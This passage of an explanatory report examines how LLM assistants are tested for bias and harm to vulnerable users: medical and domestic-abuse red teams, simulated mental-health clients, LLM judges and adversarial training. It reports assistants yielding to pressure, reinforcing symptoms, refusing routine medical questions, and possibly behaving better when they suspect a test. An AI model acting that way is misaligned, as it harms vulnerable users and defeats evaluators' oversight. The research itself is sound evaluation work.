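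Tests based on real records also conflict. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) changed the demographic labels in real, anonymised hospital cases and reports that GPT-4o's recommendations shifted in a discriminatory way in 90% of tests. But Young and Matthews describe an earlier study by other researchers, which used 40 cases from the same hospital database and found that race and sex did not affect GPT-4's or Gemini's pain ratings or opioid recommendations. The 2026 study measured decisions that compare people or options, while the earlier one asked for an assessment of one patient at a time. This difference may explain part of the disagreement, since a test of hiring, lending and medical triage found that switching from rating to ranking could matter as much as the applicant's identity.

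The objection is weaker for assistants with a memory. MIT's *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* warns that memory features could lead to unequal treatment of marginalised groups. If a user mentioned months ago that she left school at 15, that fact may be included in the model's input whenever she asks a question, much like the invented biographies. None of these experiments measured the effect on real users. An operator could measure it by comparing answer quality in real conversations across groups, but it would need to know which groups its users belong to, and many people would prefer not to say.

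### What narrows the gap

Telling models to be objective and answer the question accurately can reduce the effect of a user's self-description. Akpinar and colleagues tested this instruction on one set of short factual questions. Without it, an unrelated self-description changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 22%, relative to its accuracy with no self-description. With it, the change was 0.3%. For the older Claude 3 Sonnet, the change fell from 89% to 58%. The instruction is not a complete solution, since the losses on biomedical questions in the table above occurred despite it.

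The obvious remedy for thin coverage is broader training data, which should include real users' messages as well as tidy exam cases. None of the main experiments here trained a model on broader data, so they don't show how much it would help. Broader data would do little about prejudice in the records or raters who misjudge other people's needs. An operator can recruit raters from the groups it serves, but it then has to check the finished assistant, because a change that helps one group may harm another.

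Removing information about identity can make answers worse. When Gourabathina and colleagues removed gender from their cases, the accuracy gap between men and women tended to narrow, but overall accuracy fell by more than 7 points. Models could also still predict a patient's gender from the remaining text, and their advice differed according to the predicted gender. An operator who looked only at the gap might call this an improvement even if both men and women got worse diagnoses.

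Correcting a stereotype can also introduce a new error. The 2026 review *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* describes models that gave patients in teaching cases a stereotypical race or ethnicity. Prompting the models to revise the cases changed the mix of patients, but the new mix still didn't match who gets each disease. Students could learn a different wrong pattern from the revised cases. Safety measures can create disparities too, for instance if a guard model blocks harmless messages from one group more often than from others.

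Operators therefore need to measure accuracy, refusals and harmful advice separately for each group. Small tests are rarely enough. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups whose accuracy is around p, the number of questions needed per group is roughly

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Detecting a difference of five percentage points between groups when accuracy is about 80% takes 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 1,000 questions per group. Asking both groups the same questions can reduce that number. Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group, measuring how often answers change when everything else stays the same, and testing every configuration an operator uses. For example, a hospital that switches to a cheaper model can't rely on the old model's results.

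## What do experts find when they test these assistants as attackers would?

A counterfactual test can find only the kind of difference its designers chose to look for. Red teams search more freely because their members write their own messages and follow up on anything that looks wrong. Experts who tested assistants on medicine and domestic abuse found many faults in answers that most users would have no reason to doubt, and they often didn't have to attack the assistant to produce these faults.

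### A medical red team at work

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop organised by a team led from Stanford University. There, 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals tested ChatGPT on everyday medical work, such as suggesting treatments, summarising notes and writing to patients. Each table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. The clinicians tended to contribute realistic and ethically difficult cases, while the technical participants knew how to word prompts to test a model's limits.

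Participants could use invented patient notes or make up their own cases. The organisers asked for difficult prompts but ruled out commands that nobody would give in real medical care, such as telling the model it was a racist doctor. Participants therefore looked for weaknesses as an attacker would, but mostly by playing honest clinicians.

The participants graded the answers first, and six reviewers with medical training then rechecked them all. Two reviewers judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements. They marked any faulty passages and assigned each to one or more of four categories. A safety fault could harm a patient who followed the advice, and a privacy fault exposed information that identified a patient. Accuracy faults included invented facts and misleading statements, and bias faults repeated stereotypes or discriminated against a group.

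The team ran 376 prompts through three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and, in September 2024, through GPT-4o, which came out after the workshop. The reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 answers (20.1%) inappropriate.

| Version | Inappropriate answers out of 376 | Safety | Privacy | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 (26%) | 27 | 13 | 56 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 62 (16%) | 14 | 7 | 27 | 20 |
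| GPT-4 with internet access | 67 (18%) | 16 | 7 | 32 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 77 (20%) | 14 | 4 | 41 | 29 |

These percentages don't measure how often a hospital's own staff would get a bad answer, because the participants were trying to cause failures. All four versions are also several generations old.

Some of the most serious faults were in answers about treatment plans, the task with the lowest rate of inappropriate answers. Only 16% were inappropriate, but almost half of those (33 of 72) could have harmed a patient. When participants asked ChatGPT to check facts, 24% of the answers were inappropriate, but only 5 of those 67 raised a safety concern.

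### Faults that are hard to spot

ChatGPT often failed when a participant assumed that a questionable task was acceptable and asked for it to be done. When asked whether it was all right to leave a patient's health information in a public place, it said no. But it drafted a letter for a doctor to leave in the lobby of a patient's workplace, telling the patient that he had brain cancer. When asked directly about adjusting kidney test results for race, it usually warned that medicine has moved away from the practice, but it usually gave no such warning when asked to calculate a result with the outdated formula. A test using only direct questions would have missed both failures.

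Participants also succeeded by pressuring the assistant. One asked GPT-3.5 to play a cancer specialist and wrote as a relative of an 89-year-old patient who had declined resuscitation. The chatbot first proposed reviewing the decision with the family. When the relative threatened to sue the hospital, it replied that it would suspend the patient's instruction for the night. No real patient was involved, but an assistant with access to medical records might have actually suspended the instruction.

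Other faults took time to find. When a participant asked for scientific references on pain counselling, ChatGPT supplied three real papers with the correct journals, but none of them supported its advice. In another case, ChatGPT stated that a patient had never been pregnant, although the note it was given listed a caesarean section. A doctor who asked for a summary to save time could easily miss this error.

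The reviewers also objected to some refusals. GPT-4 declined to suggest an antidepressant dose for a 92-year-old woman with insomnia and depression, a routine question for a doctor. Red teams that count only harmful answers would record this refusal as a success.

### An update can fix the average and break an answer

GPT-4 gave 35 fewer inappropriate answers than GPT-3.5, but newer versions also failed on prompts that GPT-3.5 had handled well. Chang and colleagues report in their summary that 21.5% of the answers that were appropriate from GPT-3.5 were inappropriate in later models. Their detailed results show that the 21.5% is a share of all 376 prompts:

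376 prompts = 198 that every version handled well + 81 that only later versions failed + 97 that GPT-3.5 failed

GPT-3.5 therefore answered 198 + 81 = 279 prompts appropriately, and at least one later version failed on 81 of those (29%). An operator who looked only at the average would see an improvement and might not notice that the assistant had stopped handling a request its staff relied on.

Some of these changes would probably have happened without an update, since models' answers vary and the team collected only one answer per prompt from each version. Each prompt also had three chances to fail, one with each later version. To isolate the effect of the updates, testers would need to repeat each prompt with the old version too. The increase from 62 inappropriate answers with GPT-4 to 77 with GPT-4o is also small enough to be chance.

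Twelve prompts defeated all four versions. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been less than one, so some requests are harder than others. Operators can keep such prompts and rerun them after every update, together with prompts that used to work. The Stanford team published its prompts and reviewers' comments so that others could do this.

### What 800 findings can tell an operator

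In a larger exercise in 2024, the US Defense Department and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence tested three popular language models for use in military medicine, both to summarise clinical notes and to give medical advice as a chatbot. According to the Defense Health Agency, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts took part and reported over 800 potential biases and vulnerabilities. This total is less informative than the figure from the smaller exercise.

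DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* adds that the participants were volunteers who worked with fictional cases. The organisers hid the models' identities from them to prevent bias. A spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias but gave few other details.

We can't calculate a failure rate from the 800 findings because the department didn't say how many conversations the participants had. If they reported at most one finding per conversation, 800 findings would mean problems in 20% of 4,000 conversations, or 1% of 80,000. The total also depends on whether 50 reports of the same fault count as 50 findings or one. Without separate figures for the three models, nobody outside the exercise can tell which was safest.

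A list of findings can still be useful, because one clear example of a summary that leaves out an allergy is enough reason to fix the fault, however rare it is. The department planned to turn the results into benchmarks for judging future suppliers, and to write a guide so that its other branches could run similar exercises.

### Counting the testers' effort

A count means more if the organisers also record how hard people worked to reach it. When Meta tested its Llama 2 models in 2023, it measured

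violations per person-hour = prompts that produced a violation / total hours worked by all testers

Over several rounds of testing and retraining, testers went from finding 1.8 working prompts per hour against the smallest model to finding 0.45. The average time to find one rose from about 33 minutes to about two hours and 13 minutes. Unlike a percentage, this measure gives some idea of how long an attack would take a person.

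However, the measure depends on the testers as well as the model. It falls if they get tired or run out of ideas, and rises if the organisers hire better testers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from testers of varying skill. They considered about 35% of their own attacks successful, so the definition of success depended partly on them. Hours of work are also a poor measure for simulated users, which can hold thousands of conversations at once.

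Later exercises mostly reported attack success rates. In *HarmBench* (2024), a classifier decides whether each answer shows the harmful behaviour that the test case was meant to produce. The resulting rate is easy to compare between models, but it doesn't include how long the test cases took to write. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured the average number of attempts needed to get a violation when 40 testers attacked an OpenAI model.

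In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers attacked GPT-5 Mini before and after the model received additional training, adjusting their attacks as they went. They broke 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. The workers made more attempts per task after the training, about 52 compared with 33, so the lower success rates weren't due to them giving up sooner.

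### Harmful advice to people who are being watched

All these measures depend on somebody recognising a bad answer, which is especially hard when each statement is reasonable but following the advice would put the user in danger.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) examines LLM advice to people whose partners use phones, trackers or shared accounts to monitor and control them. The researchers, from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, collected questions from earlier studies, Reddit and Quora. They put these to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two assistants built for survivors of abuse, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

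Two researchers checked the answers against about three authoritative sources per question, including guidance from support organisations. They graded 268 answers to sincere questions and found 86% of them inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some way. GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers, 54%, and Aimee the highest, 74%. The two specialised assistants did no better overall than the general ones.

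The most common safety faults were missing warnings. Suppose a woman finds tracking software on her phone and asks how to get rid of it. An assistant might correctly tell her to reset the phone and change her passwords, but her partner will notice that he can no longer see her messages. He may become violent, and the reset may have destroyed the evidence she needed for the police. The researchers noted 88 times that an assistant failed to warn against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence, and 80 times that it failed to mention that a change could make the abuse worse.

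Some advice was also useless in the situation described. All four assistants suggested changing passwords in response to online harassment, including to someone whose former partner had posted an intimate video. They also recommended VPNs, which hide a user's internet address, against spyware already on the phone. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* suggests evaluating such answers by asking, "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?"

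The share of unsafe answers is high partly because the standard was strict. An answer could count as unsafe for leaving out a single important warning, and the researchers did not grade human advisers or ordinary web pages by the same standard. They also allowed only one message and one reply, so an assistant that asked whether the partner had access to the phone could not use the answer. Newer models may well do better, but leaving out a warning about a violent partner would be serious even under a looser standard.

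Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be. Aimee received the best average ratings on both questions, although the experts had judged its answers unsafe most often. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the answers experts considered perfect and the rest, but only 22 answers were perfect, so the test could have missed a real difference. An operator that relied on approval ratings might have chosen Aimee without learning about the missing warnings.

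The survivors did recognise some of the danger, and raised the fear of making the abuse worse 72 times. One pointed out that getting her own phone plan could start an argument with the spouse who paid the bills. A review panel would have needed both the experts, who knew which warnings were missing, and the survivors, who knew which steps they could afford or safely attempt.

The collection also included questions from people who seemed to want to spy on a partner, and all four assistants sometimes helped them. Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of these questions, though the researchers probably graded only six for each assistant. A conventional red team would concentrate on such requests and be less likely to check what the assistant tells the person being spied on.

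### Who decides what to test

Red teams often work from existing collections of harmful prompts, and the people who compile them have rather similar backgrounds. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. None had worked on red teaming with experts from other fields, and 19 studied only single messages and replies.

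The practitioners' choices determined which harms a test could find. One focused on requests for illegal advice because they seemed the most important and straightforward. Another, compiling prompts about social stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people in the United States. Those who reused an older dataset usually kept its categories of harm. Some noticed that many prompts in popular datasets reworded the same request, so a long list could cover few distinct dangers. The interviewers found that practitioners often hadn't asked whom a risk would affect, and tended to imagine a general user rather than a teenager or an elderly person, for example.

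Test data can be skewed too. If a prompt collection contains no questions from abused partners, adding more prompts of the same kind will make the score more precise but won't show whether the assistant gives them bad advice.

The interviews may not represent red teaming inside large companies, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recruited people connected with public datasets and could interview only three from industry. Meta's testing of Llama 2 involved more than 350 people, including specialists in law, civil rights and election fraud. But outside researchers depend on the public datasets and can lose access to the models. OpenAI blocked one interviewee's laboratory after its red-teaming work triggered a warning for breaking the company's terms of use.

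Specialists widen the range of tests, but their recruitment can be skewed too. The Stanford workshop took place at one academic centre and used only English prompts, and no clinical ethicist reviewed the answers. The military exercise relied on health workers who volunteered, and official accounts don't mention any patients taking part. Organisations that know a particular harm well can also design their own tests. Jankowicz (2026) reports in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the 2019 terrorist attack on Muslim worshippers in New Zealand, has tested 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalising their users.

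However, outside testers usually get access only after a company has built the system. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, criticises these events for this restriction. Participants can learn how models fail, but they have little say in what a company builds or whether a chatbot suits the task.

Late findings can still change a product if someone can act on them. A developer can retrain the model, and an operator can rewrite its instructions or remove one of its tools. The Defense Department can refuse to buy a model that fails its benchmarks. A domestic violence hotline has less influence over the developer, but it can warn survivors about an assistant's faults or stop recommending it. Participants in a public event have none of these powers, so they depend on the organisers having agreed in advance who will respond to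 their findings.

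## What do simulated vulnerable users reveal?

Human red teams can write difficult questions, but they can't easily play a depressed or delusional person through hundreds of long conversations. Asking people in a real crisis to test an assistant that may harm them would be unethical. Several research teams therefore use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person with a particular condition and goal.

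### A user, an assistant and a judge

The simulated user writes a message, the assistant under test replies, and the simulated user reads the reply before choosing what to write next. After the conversation, an LLM judge scores the assistant's replies. The assistant never sees the simulated user's instructions, which describe the person's condition and what they want from the conversation. Researchers can test many assistants with the same invented person, whom a human actor could hardly play the same way each time.

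*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with simulated counselling clients who tried to draw out harmful replies. The clients succeeded far more often in longer conversations. With up to ten turns, they succeeded in 91.6% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B and 98.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With only one exchange, the rates fell to 14.5% and 16.0%.

Part of that gap is simple arithmetic, because ten replies give an assistant ten chances to fail. If each of Llama's replies independently went wrong with probability 14.5%, the chance of at least one failure in ten would be

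1 − 0.855^10 ≈ 79%.

Tests that use single questions miss many failures, but researchers can't establish from these rates alone that an assistant's replies get worse as a conversation goes on. They have to score every turn to establish that.

### SIM-VAIL's 30 invented people

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) audited AI chatbots with a system called SIM-VAIL. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on August 7, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

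Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. A user might want the assistant to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance, become a substitute for other people, play down symptoms, or treat suffering or mania as something admirable. Each profile talked to nine models three times:

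5 vulnerabilities × 6 aims × 9 models × 3 repeats = 810 conversations

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to look for ways to get a harmful reply but not to ask for step-by-step help with self-harm, violence or crime. Conversations ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user decided the assistant had failed. The median length was eight turns.

The judges scored 13 kinds of risk from 1 to 10, including support for delusions, encouragement of dependence and poor responses to suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each of the 6,329 turns, producing 82,277 ratings, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole conversation, producing 10,530.

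On a general measure of concerning behaviour, the assistants scored highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania and lowest with those who had OCD. Scores also varied with the users' aims. They were highest when users glorified extreme states, sought to depend on the assistant or wanted support for a risky action, and lowest when users asked for reassurance.

These averages don't show how results varied with particular combinations of condition and aim. Conversations about OCD were usually among the safer ones, but not when the user tried to depend on the assistant or planned something risky. When a depressed user described suffering as a mark of depth, assistants became more likely to support self-harm. Replies to simulated healthy adults with the same six aims were much less concerning, so the aims alone don't explain the results.

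The models differed widely too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. All nine models now have successors.

Claude's score calls for some caution because Claude models also served as the simulated user and the judge. With GPT-5 in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because GPT-5's came from the original test with Claude models in both roles. A check of the judge alone is more reassuring. GPT-5.2 rescored all 810 conversations, and its overall risk scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Claude Opus 4.5's, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

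### How a kind reply can feed a symptom

Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which each reply seems supportive but the replies together strengthen whatever keeps the person unwell.

In an invented example, a man with OCD has driven home and keeps thinking that he hit a cyclist. He asks an assistant whether he would have noticed. It explains that he would almost certainly have felt or heard a collision, and he feels better for a few minutes. Then he remembers that the radio was on. The assistant answers that worry too, and he thinks of another. By the fifth question, he has learned that asking brings relief but has had no chance to learn that the doubt would fade without an answer.

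Any one of these answers would be fine for somebody who asked once, but this man's repeated asking is part of his illness. A better assistant would notice the pattern, sympathise with his distress, and gently decline to settle the question again. It might also suggest a therapist who treats OCD.

Similar kindness can do different damage elsewhere:

| Vulnerability | A reply that sounds supportive | What it may strengthen |
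|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | "You were right to notice that" | The belief that chance events carry a hidden meaning |
| Mania | Enthusiasm for a bold new plan | Urgency and impulsive decisions |
| Depression | Agreement that seeing friends is too much at the moment | Withdrawal from other people |
| Insecure attachment | A promise always to be there | Reliance on the assistant instead of people |

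Assistants that have learned from users' approval are likely to give such replies, because people in distress often welcome them.

The low scores for reassurance may partly reflect how the test worked. The turn-level judge was given one exchange at a time, without the context that the man had already asked four times. The conversation-level judge had that context, but a reassurance habit may develop over weeks, and ten turns might look harmless even to a careful reader.

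### What changes after one bad reply

Scores for concerning behaviour rose as conversations went on, most steeply in mania and psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues found four common patterns: some conversations stayed safe, some got worse gradually, some went wrong almost immediately and stayed that way, and some got worse and then recovered.

A score may rise because the assistant's earlier replies influenced its later ones, because the simulated user pushed harder, or both. To separate these causes, the researchers went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more in each conversation and changed one message at a time. In one experiment, they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version and had the assistant answer again. In the other, they kept the user's message, replaced the bad reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue.

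Both changes helped. For matched pairs, dividing the test statistic t by the square root of the number of pairs gives the size of an effect in standard deviations of the differences. With 482 pairs,

calmer user message: 38.29 / √482 ≈ 1.7

safer assistant reply: 9.33 / √482 ≈ 0.4.

The calmer message had about four times the effect, but the comparison is rough because the first experiment measured the reply to the altered message, while the second measured the reply one turn later.

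Replacing the bad reply still led to a modest but detectable improvement over the next five turns, of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, presents this as a route to safer conversations. However, the simulated user kept trying to provoke another failure, so an operator who corrects one reply would have to keep checking later ones.

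Reducing one risk could also increase another. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that a more empathetic assistant might do less overt harm but encourage more dependence. They didn't test this, and their data give it only limited support. A single statistical factor explained 62.4% of the variation across the 13 risks, so conversations that scored high on one risk usually scored high on most others. A second factor, which separated unhealthy reliance from stigma and harm to other people, explained 8.5%. An assistant could therefore score well overall and still make its users dependent.

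### Simulated patients over several weeks

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) followed simulated patients through up to four weekly therapy sessions and the days between them. All 15 patients had alcohol use disorder, which covers harmful and dependent drinking. They represented five types of drinker from a national survey, each at three stages of readiness to change.

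Gemini 2.5 Pro played the patients, with a record of ten psychological states, such as hopelessness, craving and confidence in staying sober, each rated from 1 to 5. After each message from the assistant, the patient model interpreted it in light of the patient's beliefs, updated the ratings, explained the change, chose how to cope with the emotion, and wrote a reply.

For example, a patient who thinks he is beyond help may take a suggestion to quit alcohol as an impossible demand. His hopelessness rises from 4 to 5, he concludes that the therapist has ignored his struggle, and he hides this behind a detached remark, which is all the assistant sees. After the session, the model writes a journal of the patient's week, decides whether anything bad happened, such as a relapse or a suicide attempt, and records how much the patient blames the therapy.

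The patients met six "therapists". Two were controls, a chatbot instructed to shame them and a US government booklet about drinking, which they read in portions. The other four were ChatGPT with almost no instructions, ChatGPT and Gemini instructed to use motivational interviewing, and the popular "Psychologist" on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Motivational interviewing is counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change.

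Each therapist started 30 courses of treatment, because the more common types of drinker took part more than once. That made 720 planned sessions, but only 369 took place, since many patients dropped out or died by suicide in the simulation. All 30 patients of the shaming chatbot left after one session.

| Therapist | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, almost no instructions | 217 | 7 | 3 |
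| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI's "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

ChatGPT's simulated patients had 67% more adverse outcomes when it was given instructions for motivational interviewing, which were meant to make it a better counsellor. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a therapist may have weakened the model's general safety training, though they didn't test that explanation. The assistants' ranking also depends on the measure. ChatGPT without the instructions had the fewest adverse outcomes but three suicides, compared with one for each assistant given the instructions. The differences in suicides were too small to rule out chance.

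Fewer self-harm crises occurred with the shaming chatbot than with the other chatbots, probably because its patients left before reaching one. An operator that counted only crises during conversations could mistake an assistant that drives people away for a safe one.

In the transcripts of severe crises, the main fault was co-rumination, in which two people repeatedly discuss a problem without moving towards a solution. One of Character.AI's simulated patients compared his depression to being trapped in a flooded mine. The chatbot argued with him at length about how to get out of the mine and hardly addressed the patient himself. In other exchanges, it agreed that a patient's mind was a machine for producing pain, and repeated an abusive father's opinion that his child was worthless. The simulated patient in the last exchange died by suicide after the session.

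The simulation may have helped to produce this failure. Clinicians who reviewed some of the sessions complained that the simulated patients could be melodramatic, and one described two AIs stuck in an argument over metaphors. A real patient might have stopped talking about the mine after a sentence or two. Steenstra and colleagues reply that a chatbot that goes along with a simulated delusion could probably do the same with a real one. That is a good reason to fix the chatbot, but the simulated death doesn't predict what would happen to a real patient.

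The booklet's results are another reason to doubt the simulation. Four of its 30 simulated readers died by suicide within about a month, far more than anyone would expect among real people given a leaflet about drinking. Either the patient model escalates distress too readily, or it reacts badly to reading instead of talking. The results may still be informative for comparing therapists, but not as absolute numbers.

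### When a counsellor goes along with the harm

An assistant can lead a person towards harm or merely fail to stop it. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues distinguish four roles an assistant can play (perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler), based on who starts the harm and how directly the assistant takes part. They combine these roles with seven kinds of harm, including blame, gaslighting (making people doubt their own perceptions) and encouragement of dependence, to get 28 harmful behaviours to look for.

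The enabler is the hardest to recognise. In one example, a client says that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants, and the counsellor replies that some people do prefer a natural approach. The reply is true, but a client who already takes antidepressants may take it as permission to stop. The expert annotators disagreed most about enabling replies like this.

The system, called MHSafeEval, searches for each behaviour by writing an attack and revising it up to five times using the judge's comments. Across eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, the first version of each attack succeeded in 52.9% to 87.3% of cases. Revisions raised the success rate to between 91.4% and 99.7%.

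Those rates are based on a low threshold for success. The judge rated severity from 1 to 5, and any score of 2 or higher counted, even though its instructions labelled a 2 "Minimal Concern". Because the search stopped once it reached that threshold, we can infer little from the rates about how often it could have produced serious harm.

Refusing didn't keep an assistant safe either, since a counsellor can decline a request and still blame the client for making it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate of the eight, at 85.9%, but the attacks still succeeded in 97.0% of cases.

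None of these three systems covers every kind of vulnerable user. SIM-VAIL, for instance, has no profile based on political grievance, so it provides little evidence about the risk of radicalisation that the Christchurch Call Foundation tests for.

### Can a language model judge the harm?

Every score above depends on an LLM judge, so the researchers compared the judges with people. For MHSafeEval, two experts labelled 100 conversations as harmful or not. The judge agreed with one of them 86.8% of the time. However, both called most conversations harmful, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

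κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa was 0.327, which implies a chance agreement of about 80%. The judge thus achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over chance. The paper calls this both strong alignment and "fair agreement", and the second is more accurate.

A different judge would have changed many of the results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rescored the replies, it agreed with the original judge, GPT-4o mini, between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on the model being tested. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in how the models behaved. This explanation is hard to accept because both judges scored the same replies. MHSafeEval can still find examples for an expert to read, but its percentages are a weak basis for comparing models.

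SIM-VAIL has better evidence. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 of its exchanges, and their ratings correlated with the turn-level judge's at 0.49. Two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but doctors don't agree very much about what counts as concerning.

The choice of doctors may partly explain their weaker agreement with the judge, since none of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. One of the study's own psychiatrists, who rated a third of the conversations in full, agreed with the judge more closely, but an independent psychiatrist would have been a stronger check. Microsoft, which employs the senior author, paid for the doctors' ratings. Its Copilot assistant was not among the models tested.

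Models used as judges can also score their own replies more favourably. When four of the tested models rescored the conversations, they gave their own replies scores that were on average 0.9 points lower, and so more favourable, than those from the other three judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the turn-level judge and one of the nine assistants, so the turn scores for its own replies may be too favourable, although Weilnhammer and colleagues write that no model judged itself in the main results. The overall ranking isn't affected because it used scores given by Claude Opus 4.5.

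### Do real people behave like the simulations?

The same doctors found 80% of SIM-VAIL's user messages broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1% clearly artificial. Steenstra's simulated patients did less well. Nine psychology and health professionals and students gave them an average of 3.77 out of 5 for realism, and 3.47 for whether they could pass for a real patient.

Steenstra and colleagues also had the patient model fill in standard clinical questionnaires in character. Its answers matched the profiles closely, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. This confirms the model follows its instructions, but it can't show whether a real person with the same level of hopelessness would react to a therapist the same way.

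The most direct test runs the same experiment with both real and simulated people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

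| Who or what had to name a relevant condition | Success |
|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The models, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participants, after talking to a model | Below 34.5% |

The participants' answers omitted much of the models' knowledge. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants left important information out of their first message. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

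The control group was more likely than the people who used a model to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* summarises this by saying the models were no better than traditional methods, which understates the first result.

Bean and colleagues then replaced every participant with a simulated one. The models did better with simulated users than with real people, and the results varied less. Success with simulated users was only weakly correlated with success with real ones, so a developer could not have used the simulation to predict where real users would struggle. A likely reason is that a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its instructions and describes it clearly, whereas a worried person may not know which symptom matters.

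The participants were playing a part too. Somebody with a terrible headache may describe it better than a healthy volunteer who has just read about one, or may be in too much pain to type. The three models are also old, but newer ones would need better questions for users, not just more medical knowledge, to solve the problem the study found.

Bean's simulated users made assistants look better than they were with real people. SIM-VAIL's simulated users probably make assistants look worse, because they all have a vulnerability and are trying to cause a failure. The University of Oxford warns that SIM-VAIL's findings do not estimate how often concerning conversations happen in ordinary use. To estimate that, an operator would need to know how many of its users resemble each profile and how often they push as hard as the simulated users do.

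Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", meaning that the real range of problems is at least this large. That is reasonable for the kinds of failure, since real patients are more varied than 30 profiles, but not for how often failures occur, which could be much less among users who aren't trying to provoke them. The researchers also tested the models without the system prompts, memory and filters of the finished products, any of which could make a conversation safer or more dangerous.

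### Does the assistant know it is a test?

A simulation can also mislead if the assistant recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which an assistant identified the test. But an assistant may suspect a test without mentioning it, and some recent models have mentioned such a suspicion in other safety tests.

To see how much this could matter, suppose an assistant fails in 1% of the conversations that it suspects are tests and in 20% of the others. If it suspects 90% of the test conversations, the measured failure rate is

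0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

The rate would be close to 20% with real users, whom the assistant seldom suspects of testing it. These figures are invented, and suspecting a test may not change how a model behaves. Researchers could check by giving an assistant real conversations, with the users' consent, and simulated ones about the same problems, then comparing how often it suspects a test and how it replies.

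## Does training on known failures make an assistant robust?

Developers can use the failures that red teams and simulated users find to train the next version of an assistant. Adversarial training repeats this process. Testers look for inputs that make the model fail, developers train it to respond better to those inputs, and testers attack the new version. This achieves little if the model learns to handle only the messages it was trained on, because hostile users will write different ones.

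Developers use the loop for two different problems. The first is hostile text, such as an instruction planted in an email. It is usually clear that the assistant should ignore the instruction and finish the user's task, and software can check whether it did both. The second is replying to people in distress, who aren't trying to defeat the assistant. Even clinicians disagree about the best reply to them.

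### An attacker and a defender that train together

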